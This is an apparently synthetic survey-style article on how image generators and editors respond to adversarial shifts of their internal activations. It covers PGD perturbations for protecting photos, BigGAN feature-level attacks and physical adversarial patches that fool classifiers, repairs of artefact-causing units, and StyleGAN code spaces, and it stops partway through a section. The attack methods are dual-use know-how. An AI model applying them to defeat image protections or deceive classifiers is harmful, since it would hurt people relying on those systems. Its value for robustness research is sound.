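# Robustness of image generators and editors to adversarial manipulation of their internal activations

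## How image generators work inside, and why unfamiliar activations cause trouble

An image generator is a neural network that computes a picture from random numbers, usually with a text prompt to steer it. An image editor also takes an existing picture, the source image, and changes it according to an instruction such as "make it snow". Both work in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights fixed in training, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The last layer outputs the brightness values of the pixels. The numbers that the layers compute along the way are called activations, and the component that computes one of them is called a unit.

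Anyone with the right access can shift these activations on purpose. An attacker might do it to break the generator, a researcher to learn how it breaks, and a photographer to keep strangers from editing her photos. Whether the resulting image is still usable depends on the architecture, where the shift enters, and which activations the later layers received during training.

### From a code to an image

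A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks during training. The generator $G$ takes a latent $z$, a code of typically a few hundred random numbers, and turns it into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives both photographs and generated images and outputs its estimate of the probability that an image is a photograph. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, give the original training objective as

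$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise this sum, which is high when $D$ outputs values near 1 for photographs and near 0 for generated images. It adjusts the generator's weights to lower the sum, which the generator can do only by making images that $D$ rates as real. After training, the generator runs without the discriminator and turns a code into an image in a single pass.

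The early layers compute a small, coarse grid of activations, and the later layers enlarge and refine it. BigGAN, the generator that Brock and his co-authors built, splits the code $z$ into one chunk per resolution. Each chunk, together with the class label ("dog", "volcano"), sets the scale and offset of the activations at its resolution. A change to the code can therefore disturb coarse layout and fine texture at once.

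### From noise to an image

A diffusion model begins with an array of Gaussian random numbers, the starting noise, and removes noise from it step by step. The network that does this, the denoiser, learns from spoiled pictures. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, describe the spoiling as a weighted sum of Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and a training picture $x_0$:

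$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon + \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0.$$

Both weights depend on $\bar\alpha_t$, which falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number $t$ rises. The denoiser receives $x_t$ and $t$ and outputs an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ of the noise, and training minimises the average of $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. To generate, the sampler starts at the noisy end, subtracts a fraction of the estimated noise, rescales, in the standard version adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. Early models took about 1,000 such steps, and faster samplers skip most of them. Because each step's output is the next step's input, a disturbance can shrink as the denoiser removes it along with the noise, or it can grow.

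Some diffusion models work directly on pixels, but most of the widely used ones, including Stable Diffusion, work on a compressed version of the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computation. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the image into a smaller grid of latents, $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, the denoiser works on that grid, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the denoised grid back into pixels in one pass. With a downsampling factor of 8, a 512 × 512 pixel photo becomes a 64 × 64 grid.

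The text prompt reaches the denoiser through attention, which computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V.$$

Each position in the picture supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and each word supplies a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The product $QK^\top$ measures how well every query matches every key, and the softmax turns each position's matches into weights that sum to 1. These weights determine how much each word's value contributes to the average that the position receives. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use U-Nets as denoisers, which are convolutional networks that shrink the grid and enlarge it again. Newer denoisers are transformers, which divide the grid into tokens and rely on attention throughout.

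### How an editor takes in the source image

The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces editors from GANs, through diffusion models from 2022 onward, to diffusion transformers and models that generate a picture piece by piece. A GAN doesn't take a photo as input, so GAN editors first search for a code that reproduces the photo and then change that code. Diffusion editors take the photo as input directly.

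*FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion transformer that edits images. A frozen encoder turns the source image into latent tokens, and the model appends them to the tokens of the new picture, which start as noise. Attention runs over the joined sequence, so every token of the new picture can draw on every token of the source. An extra coordinate in the position labels (0 for the new picture, 1 for the source) distinguishes the two. After the last denoising step, the decoder converts the new picture's tokens into pixels. Everything the editor preserves, such as a face or a logo, has to pass from source tokens to new tokens through attention.

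Some editors process the source image in two ways. *WeAgent-MMGenEdit* (2026) sends it through the encoder and also through a vision-language model, a network that processes pictures and text together and gives the denoiser a description of what the picture means. If a change to the photo garbles the encoder's latents, that description may remain intact. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) has no such backup, because it feeds the source image only to the diffusion transformer and not to its vision-language model. In *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), as in most latent diffusion models, the encoder runs only when there is a source image, but the decoder always runs, so damage to the encoder's output affects only editing while a fault in the decoder affects every picture.

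### Three ways to shift the activations

A person can change the input image, and the altered pixels then alter activations all the way down. In the notation of *SPIN* (2026), a method for protecting photos, the altered photo is $x_\delta = \Pi_{[0,1]}(x+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\Pi_{[0,1]}$ clips every pixel to the valid range. No value of $\delta$ may exceed a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, for example 8/255 of the brightness range, so that people hardly notice the change. The usual way to find $\delta$ is projected gradient descent (PGD):

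$$\delta_{k+1} = \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_k + \eta\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L(x+\delta_k)\big).$$

$L$ measures the damage, such as how far the encoder's latent has moved from its original value. The gradient $\nabla_\delta L$ gives the direction to change each pixel to raise $L$. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small step $\eta$. Clipping then brings any value outside the budget back within it. With a step of 1/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel reaches its limit after eight steps in the same direction.

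$L$ can target any part of the editor. *DiE-VL* (2026) lists protections aimed at the encoding, the latents, the early denoising steps, and the flow of source information through a diffusion transformer. Delivering the perturbation requires no access to the editor, since the photo only has to end up there. Computing the perturbation requires gradients from a model, which is the target itself in a white-box attack and a stand-in in a transfer attack.

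Attackers and people protecting photos use the same mathematics but need different evidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* that white-box results show the worst an attacker could do, while a protector can rarely inspect the service that will process her photo and cannot revise the perturbation once she has published it. Of the 29 methods they list for protecting released images from editing or animation, 8 rely on white-box access, 15 on components shared by the target model and the model used to compute the perturbation, and only 6 on transfer to unrelated models.

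Changing the latent code or the starting noise requires an interface that accepts them, or a copy of the model. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021) class someone who controls the code but has no access to the weights as a partial black-box adversary. A gradient search also requires the weights. It is mostly testers who change these inputs. A photographer cannot, because whoever runs the editor supplies the noise.

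Changing hidden values directly means stopping the computation at some layer, replacing the activations $h$ with $h + \delta$, and letting the remaining layers continue. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) did this in a GAN by moving the activations of intermediate layers along their main directions of variation. *GAN Dissection* (2018) switched off 20 units it had linked to artefacts, in order to repair pictures. Such changes need full control of the running model, which researchers have when the weights are public. An attacker would have to break into the server or distribute a doctored copy. Direct changes show which layers are fragile without a search for an input that disturbs them, but they are limited as evidence because there may be no photo within the budget that causes the same shift.

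### Why training leaves unfamiliar activations unchecked

Training lowers the average loss over the examples that pass through the network. Take a layer that computes $y = Wh$. The gradient of the loss with respect to its weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\, h^{\top},$$

so every update is built from an activation vector $h$ that the layer actually received. Suppose some direction $v$ is at right angles to every such $h$. Then $h^\top v = 0$, no gradient update ever changes $Wv$, and the layer's response to $v$ stays where random initialisation left it (apart from any general shrinking of the weights). Real activations seldom avoid a direction completely, but they vary very little along many, and there the constraint is weak. Nothing guarantees that the response is bad. Training has simply never tested it.

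Some units tolerate much larger shifts than others. For example, unit A might have a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary pictures and unit B one of 0.1. Adding 0.5 to each shifts A by half a standard deviation and B by five. If their values follow a Gaussian, about 62% of A's lie at least that far from the mean, but only about one in 1.7 million of B's do. If pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white) and the weight connecting B to a pixel is 8, B ordinarily moves the pixel by about 0.8. The shift moves it by 8 × 0.5 = 4, twice the width of the range, so the pixel saturates at white whatever its value was before. A would need a weight of only 0.8 to have the same ordinary influence, and the shift would then brighten the pixel by 0.4. Experimenters who want comparable shifts therefore scale each one by the unit's standard deviation.

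A combination of activations can also be strange when each value alone is normal. Take two units with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.99, so that they nearly always rise and fall together. At the point (1, −1) each is one standard deviation from its mean. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean relative to the data's own spread in that direction, gives

$$d = \sqrt{x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + 1 + 2(0.99)}{1-0.99^2}} = \sqrt{200} \approx 14.1,$$

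where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The point (1, 1) has a distance of about 1. A unit in the next layer that subtracts one value from the other has received differences with a standard deviation of 0.14 throughout training, and now receives 2. A unit that adds them receives 0, its usual mean, and nothing happens.

Activations far from natural ones may or may not damage the picture. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) analyses both cases. A shift $v$ with $Wv = 0$ is harmless to the layer with weights $W$, however far it moves the activations from natural ones. Other shifts activate "hidden pathways", the paper's term for parts of the network that stay inactive on all natural inputs. In the paper's small example, one unit adds two activations, subtracts two others, and outputs zero if the result is negative.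 For the four natural inputs the result is 0, 0, −1 and −2, so the unit always outputs zero. The intervention then adds the difference between the average activations of two classes, a common way to push a network from one answer to another. For one input the unit now outputs 0.5, which alone flips the classification. The example is a toy, and the paper's measurements on large networks come from language models, so the work shows how image generators could fail this way but not how often they do.

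Older image generators do show the expected pattern. Brock and his co-authors trained BigGAN on Gaussian codes and then fed it codes from which they had removed the large values. Each remaining value was ordinary, but the codes were too short overall, because Gaussian vectors with many entries nearly always have about the same length. Some models produced better pictures, while others produced saturated blotches. Only 16% of the models tolerated the change. With a training penalty that makes the generator respond more smoothly, 60% did, so developers can train some tolerance into a generator.

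Diffusion models can produce values outside the range of their training data even without an adversary. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, found this in Imagen, a pixel-space diffusion model from Google. Strengthening the prompt's influence pushed the model's estimates of the clean picture outside the interval from −1 to 1, which contains all pixel values in the training pictures. The denoiser then continued from its own out-of-range output, and the images became oversaturated and unnatural. Clipping the estimates back into the interval at every step prevented blank images but left some oversaturation.

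### What goes wrong in the picture, and how to measure it

Five measurements recur in work on this subject.

- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. A classifier network converts each image into features, and FID is the distance between the two sets' feature averages and covariances; lower is better.
- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares two images pixel by pixel. It equals $10\log_{10}(\text{MAX}^2/\text{MSE})$ decibels, where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE the mean squared difference, so higher means closer.
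- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images and equals 1 when they are identical.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is the distance between the activations that two images produce in a pretrained network. It follows human judgements of likeness better than pixel differences do, and lower means more alike.
- The CLIP score measures how well an image fits a text. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, converts both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, often multiplied by a constant.

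Scores that compare two images need a baseline, because an autoencoder loses detail even without an attack. Batifol and his co-authors passed 4,096 photos through several autoencoders and measured a PSNR of 31.1 dB and an SSIM of 0.896 for FLUX, compared with 25.0 dB and 0.720 for the original Stable Diffusion. A perturbation that changes every pixel by the full budget of 8/255 gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB. By PSNR, Stable Diffusion's autoencoder therefore changes an untouched photo more than the perturbation does, so if the perturbation ruins an edit, the cause is its direction rather than its size.

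In one form of damage, the scene is still recognisable but has visible artefacts, such as stains, false colours or warped parts. These can have a local cause. *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* (2021) shows a GAN image in which one unit's activation closely matches the damaged region. In another form, the image is meaningless, with no recognisable scene. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) reports such images from a GAN-trained model when the requested attributes were far from those of the source image. The discriminator had not been trained on such combinations, so it could not correct the generator.

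The remaining possibility is a sharp, plausible picture of the wrong thing. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, searched for starting noise that made the requested object disappear or look distorted. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, human annotators confirmed 80.7% of the failures, and only 12.7% of the noise arrays failed statistical tests for Gaussian noise, so a generator can fail even when its starting noise looks typical. It can also fail without an adversary. For a handful of categories that the models handle poorly, random noise gave irrelevant pictures 9.2% of the time in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50.5% of the time in GLIDE, an early OpenAI model. Experiments that measure how often an attack causes wrong content have to subtract this background rate.

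Wrong content is also the failure that automatic scores most easily miss. Saharia and colleagues used human raters because FID does not fully match perceived quality and CLIP is poor at counting. Suppose someone uploads a portrait, asks an editor to put the person in a café, and receives a flawless picture of a stranger in a café. A set of such pictures can have a good FID, and each can have a good CLIP score, even though none shows the person in the source image. If that person had protected the portrait against editing, the protection has worked.

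## BigGAN: changing activations layer by layer

In an early study of shifted activations, *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) changed the activations inside BigGAN, then among the best image generators, until a classifier mislabelled the picture. Human judges decided which results counted, because automatic scores can miss wrong content. The study was looking for weaknesses in classifiers, but its method works only while BigGAN still draws a recognisable object, so the results also give some indication of how much disturbance the generator can tolerate.

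### The search for a perturbation

The generator is a chain of layers, $g = g_n \circ \cdots \circ g_1$, and the BigGAN model in this study has 18. After layer $i$ has computed its activations, the method adds a perturbation $p_i$ and passes the sum on:

$$g'(z;p) = (g'_n \circ \cdots \circ g'_1)(z + p_0), \qquad g'_i(a) = g_i(a) + \sigma_i \odot p_i.$$

Here $p_0$ shifts the latent code, $\sigma_i$ contains the standard deviation of every activation at layer $i$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. An entry of 1 in $p_i$ therefore shifts the corresponding activation by one standard deviation.

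Each search starts from a random code, an intended class $y$ that BigGAN receives as an input, and a randomly chosen wrong class $t$. Gradient descent then adjusts the perturbations at all layers together to lower

$$\ell = \max_j f(x)_j - f(x)_t,$$

where $f(x)_j$ is the classifier's score for class $j$ on the picture $x$. The loss reaches zero when $t$ has the highest score.

A small change is less likely to turn the object into something else. The search therefore keeps the total size of the perturbation below a limit $\varepsilon$, which it relaxes a little after every step:

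$$\|p\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \|p_i\|^2} \le \varepsilon_k, \qquad \varepsilon_0 = 1, \qquad \varepsilon_{k+1} = 1.03\,\varepsilon_k + 0.1.$$

The limit passes 4.2 after 19 steps and 36 after 75. The search stops at the first perturbation that produces the label $t$. A faster-growing limit would save computation but give larger perturbations.

A change of size 4.2 shifts a unit by 4.2 standard deviations if it is confined to that unit, but shifts each activation by only 0.0042 standard deviations if it is spread evenly over a million. So no single activation has to leave its normal range, although the combination may never have occurred in training.

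The resulting changes are often coherent. To get a volcano labeled "goldfish", the search darkened the sky, added erupting lava and a rocky outcrop, and flattened the cone slightly. To get a sea snake labeled "crossword", it moved the snake and roughened the sea floor.

### Coarse and fine features

Dunn and colleagues attacked four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos in 1,000 classes. ResNet50 was a standard classifier of the time, and EfficientNet-B4 was the most accurate one with public weights. The other two were pixel-robust versions of ResNet50, whose developers had trained them on photos with small adversarial pixel changes. For each classifier, the search succeeded on more than 80% of the pictures. The mean perturbation sizes were:

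| Classifier | All layers | First six layers | Middle six | Last six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 4.2 | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 36 | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| Pixel-robust ResNet50, trained with PGD | 36 | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| Pixel-robust ResNet50, trained with a faster one-step method | 35 | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Only numbers within a column are comparable, because early layers tend to have more influence on the picture than late ones.

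In BigGAN's last six layers, which control texture and fine detail, fooling the pixel-robust classifiers took perturbations 14 to 19 times as large as fooling the ordinary ResNet50 did. (The paper's text calls the robust classifiers' figures "lower" here, evidently by mistake, since they are higher in both its table and its argument.) In the first six layers, which control shape and layout, the robust classifiers were fooled by perturbations about a third as large as those needed for the ResNet50.

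The paper's explanation is that ordinary classifiers rely mainly on texture, so a small change in texture misleads them, while a change in shape has to be large to do so. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore faint texture, so it depends more on shape. That training doesn't ensure that the classifier uses shape sensibly, so a reshaped mountain can now mislead it.

The abstract goes further, calling adversarial training against pixel changes "counterproductive". The table supports this only for coarse features. When the search could change all layers, fooling the pixel-robust ResNet50s took perturbations more than eight times as large as fooling the ordinary one, although EfficientNet-B4 matched them without adversarial training. On handwritten digits, a much simpler task, adversarial training neither helped nor hurt against coarse changes.

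*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by much of the same group, supports the distinction between coarse and fine features. The researchers tested two pixel-robust classifiers on pictures that had fooled EfficientNet-B4. The classifiers correctly labelled 56% and 53% of the pictures made by ordinary pixel attacks, but 27% and 24% of those made by changing activations in BigGAN's first six layers.

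### When the picture fails, the attack fails

The altered picture has to make the classifier output $t$ while still showing an object of class $y$. Larger perturbations make it easier to get the wrong label but harder to preserve the object. If the object becomes unrecognizable, no label is correct, so a label such as "goldfish" is no longer evidence of a fault in the classifier. If the perturbation redraws the object as a goldfish, the classifier is right. In one published example that comes close to this, the search for a way to get a mountain tent labeled "Norwich terrier" flattened the mountains and added a rock shaped like a dog.

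Dunn and colleagues had five people judge the pictures and took the majority vote. The judges first looked at BigGAN's untouched picture beside the name of its class. They could answer that it showed this class, showed something else, was unclear, or showed nothing meaningful. If the picture passed, they judged the altered version in the same way. An altered picture that no longer showed its class counted as a failed attack, whatever the classifier's output. The picture doesn't have to look real, because a classifier that recognises an unrealistic palace but switches to "castle" when clouds appear still has a fault.

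Dunn and colleagues reported in 2021 that about 80% of the altered pictures kept their class, and the judges rejected the rest. A tighter limit on the perturbation reduces rejections but makes the search take longer.

The judges also rejected between 24% and 42% of BigGAN's original images, depending on the experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the 2021 paper's remark that the generator consistently draws the intended class. Some of the images rejected after perturbation had therefore probably only just passed before it, so the perturbation may not explain every rejection.

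The changes that survive are often large. Across 1,000 pictures, every altered version was further from its original than pixel attacks usually allow, measured by either total distance or the largest change to any one pixel. Moving a dog across a lawn changes thousands of pixels, but the picture still shows a dog on a lawn. BigGAN's later layers can turn a shift in the early layers into that kind of change.

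The images BigGAN tends to generate also limit which changes the search can make. In one test, the 2021 paper trained a classifier to tell oranges from lemons by whether leaves were present. When the search altered pictures of oranges so that the classifier labelled them lemons, 69% visibly lost leaves. In the other direction, only 11% gained them, most likely because BigGAN seldom generates lemons among leaves.

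Later layers can even cancel a shift. *GAN Dissection* (2018) worked with Progressive GAN, an older generator whose training starts at low resolution and adds finer layers. The experimenters took 20 units in its fourth layer that cause doors and set them, at one position, to the values they usually have where there is a door. This added a door to a church wall, matching the building's style and orientation, but added nothing to the sky or a tree. The same shift affected later layers less in those places than it did near a building. The paper could not explain how the later layers suppress the shift.

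Where in a layer the perturbation is added also matters. Many layers end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A perturbation added after the ReLU can make an activation negative, and the next layer never received negative values from it in training. Dunn and colleagues therefore added the perturbation before the ReLU in a small generator of handwritten digits. That generator's last step is a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and can remove much of a perturbation's effect. Adding 0.5 to an input of 0 raises the output from 0.50 to 0.62, but adding it to an input of 4 raises the output only from 0.982 to 0.989.

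### Using BigGAN to make adversarial patches

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, put the same idea to more practical use by optimising BigGAN's activations to produce a patch, a small picture that makes a classifier mislabel any photo containing it. Pixel-by-pixel optimisation also produces such patches, but they tend to look like coloured noise, and a person can learn little about the classifier from them. BigGAN's patches contain things a person can describe, such as coloured balls.

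The search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,\tau,l)),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is the change to BigGAN's activations, and $A$ applies a random transformation $\tau$, such as blur or rotation, and inserts the patch into the photo $x$ at a random place $l$. $C$ is the classifier, and the cross-entropy $L_{\text{x-ent}}$ is low when $C$ gives the target class a high probability. Because the average runs over many photos, transformations and places, the patch cannot depend on any one of them.

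The term $L_{\text{reg}}$ penalises fine, noisy patterns. Optional "disguise" terms reward a patch that BigGAN's discriminator rates as real and that a second classifier confidently assigns to a class other than the target. They guard against patches that simply show the target, a problem that human judges dealt with in the BigGAN study. If a patch shows a fly, labelling it "fly" is no evidence of a fault in the classifier. The disguise isn't perfect. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane, but its colours and markings resemble a pufferfish's.

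Other versions of the attack changed part of the activations for a whole generated picture. Replacing a square block of positions across all channels inserted a local feature, while replacing a quarter of the channels at every position changed the texture throughout. The channel attack was very easy on a single picture, but Casper and colleagues found it difficult to make one channel change work on pictures of every class.

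The patches also worked when printed. The team made 100 disguised patches, printed the ten strongest and photographed each beside nine household objects. The classifier gave the target class a mean probability of 0.312, more than half of what the same patches achieved digitally. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.318. A typical patch would do worse, because these ten were selected for strength.

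To check that they had understood the fault, the team replaced the patches with photos of real objects. The patches that made the classifier mistake bees for flies contained coloured balls, so the team pasted a traffic light into a photo of a bee. The classifier had given the original photo a 55% probability of being a bee, and it gave the altered one a 97% probability of being a fly. For most such attacks, the team tried up to ten natural objects and showed the six photos out of 50 in which the effect was strongest. This proves that the faults exist, but not that they are common.

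Training the classifier on the altered pictures improved its accuracy in telling apart similar classes, such as alligator and crocodile, by an average of 42 percentage points across five pairs. This training makes the classifier more robust but does not change BigGAN. The attack can only be as good as the generator it uses, so the paper recommends repeating it with newer generators.

### Units that produce artefacts

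GANs also produce flawed images without an attacker, and researchers have traced some of the flaws to particular units. In this work, a unit is one channel, a grid of activations covering the whole image.

*GAN Dissection* searched by hand for units associated with artefacts. The experimenters viewed the ten pictures that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in the fourth layer of a Progressive GAN, and in about ten minutes marked 20 units whose pictures showed artefacts. They then generated 10,000 pictures in which those units were highly active. Setting the 20 units to zero lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4% of the time. The gain was measured on pictures selected for being bad, so it is weak evidence about the generator's average output.

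An automatic version computes an FID for each unit from the pictures that activate it most. Ten of the 20 units with the worst scores were also on the hand-made list.

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found the units with a classifier instead. They labelled 2,000 pictures by hand as normal or defective and trained a classifier on them. A standard method for explaining classifiers, GradCAM, then marked the region of each defective picture that led to the verdict. Each unit received a defective score,

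$$DS_u = \frac{1}{|X_a|}\sum_{x \in X_a} \frac{|A_u(x) \cap L_a(x)|}{|A_u(x) \cup L_a(x)|},$$

where $X_a$ is the set of defective pictures, $A_u(x)$ the area where unit $u$ is most active and $L_a(x)$ the marked region. The score is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap.

Setting many units to zero removes stains but also degrades trees and buildings. The repair that worked best was gentler. In each of the early layers up to the sixth, it took the 20% of units with the highest scores and multiplied their activations by $0.9\,(1 - DS_u)$, with the scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The worst units fell almost to zero and the others kept part of their strength. The FIDs, for 1,000 defective pictures from each of three Progressive GANs, were:

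| Pictures | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective, unrepaired | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units switched off | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID switched off | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units with the highest defective score switched off | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Gradual repair over several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal pictures, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

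The gradual repair closed 94% of the gap to normal pictures for churches, 64% for bedrooms, and only 23% for faces. Human raters judged about half the repaired pictures normal in all three cases. Some repairs had side effects, such as removing glasses along with a damaged background or turning one face to a different angle. In a test with just 100 pictures on StyleGAN2, a newer generator, a modified version of the method lowered the FID only from 117.91 to 113.08.

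Both methods need real photos or human labels. *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* (2021) uses only the generator's own activations. It builds on the idea that artefact units tend to be active only in a small region of the latent space. The method changes one entry of the latent code at a time, in both directions, until the unit's activation reaches zero or the search reaches its limit. It then fits a parabola through the two end points and the starting point. If an activation $h$ falls to zero at distance $r$ on both sides, the curvature is $-h/r^2$. An activation of 3 that vanishes at a distance of 2 gives −0.75, and one that lasts to a distance of 10 gives −0.03. The method averages the curvature over all entries of the code, and a strongly negative average marks a narrowly active unit.

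The paper scored 10,000 random codes for each of seven generators. On a measure that compares each picture with real photos, pictures from the 1,000 codes with the strongest curvature were less realistic than random ones in all seven, although the difference for horses was within the noise. Turning down the 100 most narrowly active units raised the realism of these pictures in five generators and lowered it in two. The repaired pictures scored clearly better than random ones in only one generator, a StyleGAN2 model trained on faces.

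Training may itself produce such narrow units. Suppose that, for some code, a unit's activation lowers the discriminator's rating of the picture. If $h$ is the vector of activations entering the unit and $w$ its weights, a training step changes the unit's input to

$$h^\top w^{+} = h^\top w + \delta\,\|h\|^2,$$

where $\delta$ is negative if the unit is active. The step therefore makes the unit less active for that code. Repeated over many codes, such steps shrink the region in which the unit is active. If training ends before the region has disappeared, a few codes still activate the unit and produce the artefact. The paper derives this for the original form of GAN and calls it a partial explanation.

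An attacker could try to damage a good picture by turning these units up. All three papers report only turning them down, so their results don't show how much damage turning them up would do.

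## StyleGAN codes and diffusion starting noise

The BigGAN experiments relied on access to the generator's hidden layers. An adversary without that access may still be able to choose a generator's input, such as a StyleGAN code or a diffusion model's starting noise. Researchers know or can estimate the distribution of these inputs, so they can calculate how unusual a given input is. This makes the inputs a good test of the idea that images degrade when a generator operates outside the region covered by its training.

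### StyleGAN's three spaces

StyleGAN is a family of GANs that Nvidia introduced in 2018. Each model starts from $z$, a vector of 512 random numbers in a space called Z. A small mapping network turns $z$ into another vector of 512 numbers, $w$, and the space of its outputs is called W. Each layer of the generator receives a copy of $w$, which adjusts the strength of every channel in that layer. A version that generates 1024 × 1024 pixel images has 18 of these layers.

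The 18 copies of the vector are normally identical. If they are allowed to differ, a code has 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers, and the space of codes is called W+. Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* that researchers use this name in two ways. Some require that the mapping network could have produced each vector, while others allow any 18 vectors. Searches for codes usually allow any vectors, so they can reach combinations that never occurred in training.

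Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, tested how much this freedom adds. They took a StyleGAN trained only on faces and searched W+ for codes that reproduce a given picture $I$, starting from the average code $\bar w$ and minimising

$$L = L_{\text{percept}}(G(w), I) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\,\|G(w) - I\|^2.$$

The first term compares the activations that the two pictures produce in a classifier, and the second compares their $N$ pixel values. The search reproduced faces best, but it also gave recognisable copies of cats, dogs, cars and paintings. The averages over 25 pictures were:

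| Picture | Remaining loss, relative to faces | Distance of the code from the average code |
|---|---|---|
| Human face | 1.0 | 31 |
| Cat | 2.4 | 71 |
| Dog | 3.0 | 75 |
| Car | 4.5 | 83 |
| Painting | 11.4 | 104 |

A code far outside the region that training filled can therefore still give a good picture, but the codes around it do not. Codes halfway between those of two faces give a convincing blend, but codes halfway between those of two cars do not. Codes halfway between those of different kinds of pictures produce the outlines of human faces.

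Abdal and colleagues suspect that the early layers still build a face and the later layers paint over it. Another of their experiments, in which they kept a picture's codes for the first nine layers and replaced the last nine with those of another picture, fits this explanation. Faces kept their structure and took on the new colours and textures, while the non-face pictures lost their structure. If the early layers had contained the shape of the car, it should have survived.

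### Accurate copies that edit badly

The search for a code that accurately reproduces an image checks the generator's output only at that code. An edit, such as making a person older or turning a car, moves to a neighbouring code, and nothing ensures that this code also produces a sensible picture.

Tov and colleagues show this with images that look the same but have different codes. They generated a car from a code in W, found another code in unrestricted W+ that reproduces the same image, and applied the same edits to both codes. The car from W kept its shape, while the other warped.

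They then trained two encoders, networks that compute a code from a photo in one pass. The first was trained only to reproduce the photo. The second was also trained to keep its codes close to W. It outputs one base vector and an offset for each remaining layer, and a penalty $\sum_i \|\Delta_i\|$ keeps the offsets small. In addition, a discriminator is trained to distinguish the encoder's vectors from real outputs of the mapping network, while the encoder is trained to produce vectors that the discriminator misclassifies as real.

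For faces, the 18 vectors from the unconstrained encoder were an average distance of 325 from their own mean, compared with 20 for the constrained one. These distances come from StyleGAN2, the next version, and are not comparable with those in the table. Staying close to W raised the copies' LPIPS error from 0.17 to 0.23 for faces and from 0.36 to 0.45 for horses, but left it at 0.32 for cars. When 87 people compared edited pictures, though, they found the constrained encoder's more realistic in 86% of comparisons for faces, 82% for cars and 87% for horses.

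FID would have led to the opposite conclusion for faces and cars. The constrained encoder's edited faces scored clearly worse on it, at 81 against 62. Tov and colleagues attribute such conflicts to FID being sensitive to inaccurate copying. For example, if an encoder gave every man a realistic beard, each picture would look real but the set would no longer match the originals.

### A penalty on improbable codes

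A search can also stay near W without a trained encoder by using a formula for how improbable a code is. The distribution of W is lopsided and hard to describe. Most of the lopsidedness comes from the last operation in the mapping network, a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 and leaves positive ones alone. Wulff and Torralba (2020), in *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space*, undo this by multiplying the negative numbers by 5. The result $x$ is close to a Gaussian with some mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.

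Zhu, Abdal and colleagues (2020), in *Improved StyleGAN Embedding*, make the same correction and then rotate and rescale the result so that every direction has variance 1:

$$v = \Lambda^{-1/2}\,U^{\top}(x - \mu), \qquad \Sigma = U \Lambda U^{\top}.$$

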